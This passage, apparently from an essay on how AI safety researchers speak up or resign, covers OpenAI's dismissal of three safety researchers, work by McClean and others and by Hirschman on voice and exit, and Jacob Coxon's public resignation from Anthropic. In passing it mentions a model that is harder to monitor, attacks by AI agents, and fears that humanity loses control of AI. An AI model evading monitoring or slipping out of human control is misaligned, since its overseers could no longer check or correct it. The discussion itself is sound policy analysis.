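When news of the dismissals came out on 1 October, OpenAI said the three researchers had mishandled sensitive information outside its procedures. On 8 October, the researchers published a letter to the company's oversight bodies, including the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI replied the next day that a thorough investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). It also said that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

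In their letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny acting outside their jobs. They say that Korbak tried to follow policies that the company was still writing during an unprecedented investigation. Balesni, by their account, kept his managers informed, discussed his work with board members and senior executives, and removed sensitive details before sharing documents. Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting. They say that she asked the IT department to remove her access, but the department failed to do so, and that when she later opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes. They also deny leaking information to the press about a new kind of model that is harder to monitor.

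Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that, according to Korbak, OpenAI told him in person, not in writing, that it had dismissed him because of how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," Korbak wrote. OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct with several clear violations. It did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident, and it did not disclose the specific reasons.

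Both sides could be partly right. A company can dismiss someone for a real breach that it would have forgiven in a less troublesome employee. Judging the case would require knowing the policies in force on the relevant dates, any permission the researchers had, and how OpenAI treated other employees who made similar mistakes. None of that was public in the first days after the letter. OpenAI may have legal reasons for not discussing former staff, and the three researchers have their reputations to protect.

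Korbak and colleagues also say that the dismissals and the rumours about them have made former colleagues afraid to speak. They were well placed to hear this, but they don't say in their letter how many people are afraid, and colleagues who weren't afraid had less reason to contact them. Even if OpenAI acted properly, employees who don't know what their colleagues did wrong can't tell which of their own habits might get them dismissed, so the cautious ones will stop talking to outside evaluators altogether.

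Granting the letter's requests would partly fix this. The three asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations, and to keep its promise to give independent evaluators access similar to an employee's. A written rule would also help the company, which could cite it in any future dismissal for breaking it.

Researchers elsewhere can get some protection by obtaining written permission that names the recipient and the documents before they share anything. This is tedious in a fast investigation. But California law doesn't list outside evaluators among the recipients of protected reports, so a researcher who shares information with one may have to rely on the company's permission.

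### Leaving

Resignation often follows a period of speaking up. In *When Does Voice Lead to Exit?*, Elizabeth McClean, Ethan Burris and James Detert (2013) studied this link across the units of a restaurant chain. They found that more voice was followed by more departures in units whose managers were not open to change, had no part in higher-level decisions and lacked access to resources. There was no such increase where managers had these qualities.

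The managers in the study could fail their staff by being unwilling or unable to act. A safety team might therefore lose people even if its head agrees with every concern but has no say over release dates. A link found across units doesn't show why any one person left. Still, if several people leave a team that used to complain a lot, its leaders should look at what happened to the complaints.

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, Hirschman was sceptical of the belief, common among people thinking of leaving, that they can do more good by staying. He drew on an account by James Thomson, a former White House official, of people in Lyndon Johnson's government who had doubts about the Vietnam War. Johnson would greet one of them with "Well, here comes Mr. Stop-the-Bombing." Once the doubters had an accepted role, others could predict and discount what they said, while the doubters felt they had done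 their duty.

A researcher can guard against this by writing down in advance what would count as influence. They might decide to stay if, within the next six months, the company runs the biology test or moves a release for safety reasons. If neither happens, it becomes harder to claim that staying is working.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a pretraining researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned publicly from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly and that they were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*).

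He left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his equity there would have vested, according to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*. That makes it hard to accuse him of protecting his Anthropic shares, though he still had equity in OpenAI.

There is little evidence about what he raised internally. Neither Mills's interview nor the Associated Press report in Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) mentions a concern that he took to his managers and they rejected. He may have raised some privately. But he told Mills that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, and that he was worried about what the pressure to race would lead to. On the public record, he left over where the industry is heading, so his departure is weak evidence of whether Anthropic's internal channels work.

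Those channels might not have helped him much anyway. He objected that private companies were racing to build something they couldn't control, and no clause in a safety framework forbids that. Many of his colleagues also already believed what he told the public by resigning. He said in ABC News' *Former Anthropic, OpenAI employee sounds alarm over AI development pace* (2026) that people in every part of the company discussed the big risks about twice a week.

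Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him and put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. According to Stanciuc, Hubinger added that Anthropic was trying its best but "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment ...". He was still employed there when he wrote this, so at least one senior employee could raise such concerns publicly without leaving.

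According to *Anthropic Researcher Quits* (Gonzales, 2026), Anthropic responded that it had always acknowledged both the benefits and the dangers of AI, and it has argued for legally enforceable ways for companies to coordinate. Coxon wanted something similar. He charged that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, but he also called Anthropic "far and away the most responsible player" compared with OpenAI. These statements are consistent if he thought that even the better of the two fell short of what the danger required.

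Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) quotes one House Democrat as saying, "We should absolutely act, and act with urgency." Four days after the resignation, Amodei published his essay calling for a slower pace, which Coxon welcomed as a substantial step. Sam Altman and Elon Musk also said development needed to slow down. On 5 October, Coxon told the New York City Council he thought humanity was more likely than not to lose control of AI on its current path.

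It is hard to know how much of this Coxon caused. Sanders had already called for AI regulation, and Amodei gave other reasons for his essay. Coxon said the response surprised him and showed that the moment was "ripe". The attacks by AI agents that summer had already alarmed people, and the same post might have gone unnoticed a year earlier. Most people who resign over safety get no such audience, so a researcher deciding whether to leave has little reason to expect one.

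Resignation suits a concern like Coxon's better than one like the late biology test. If the researcher resigns on 8 April, the company loses the person who was pushing for the test, and the launch may go ahead on 3 May with nobody left to object. Before leaving, the researcher should file the memo and the missed dates through the non-compliance channel and ask the person who runs the test to take over the request for a second evaluator.
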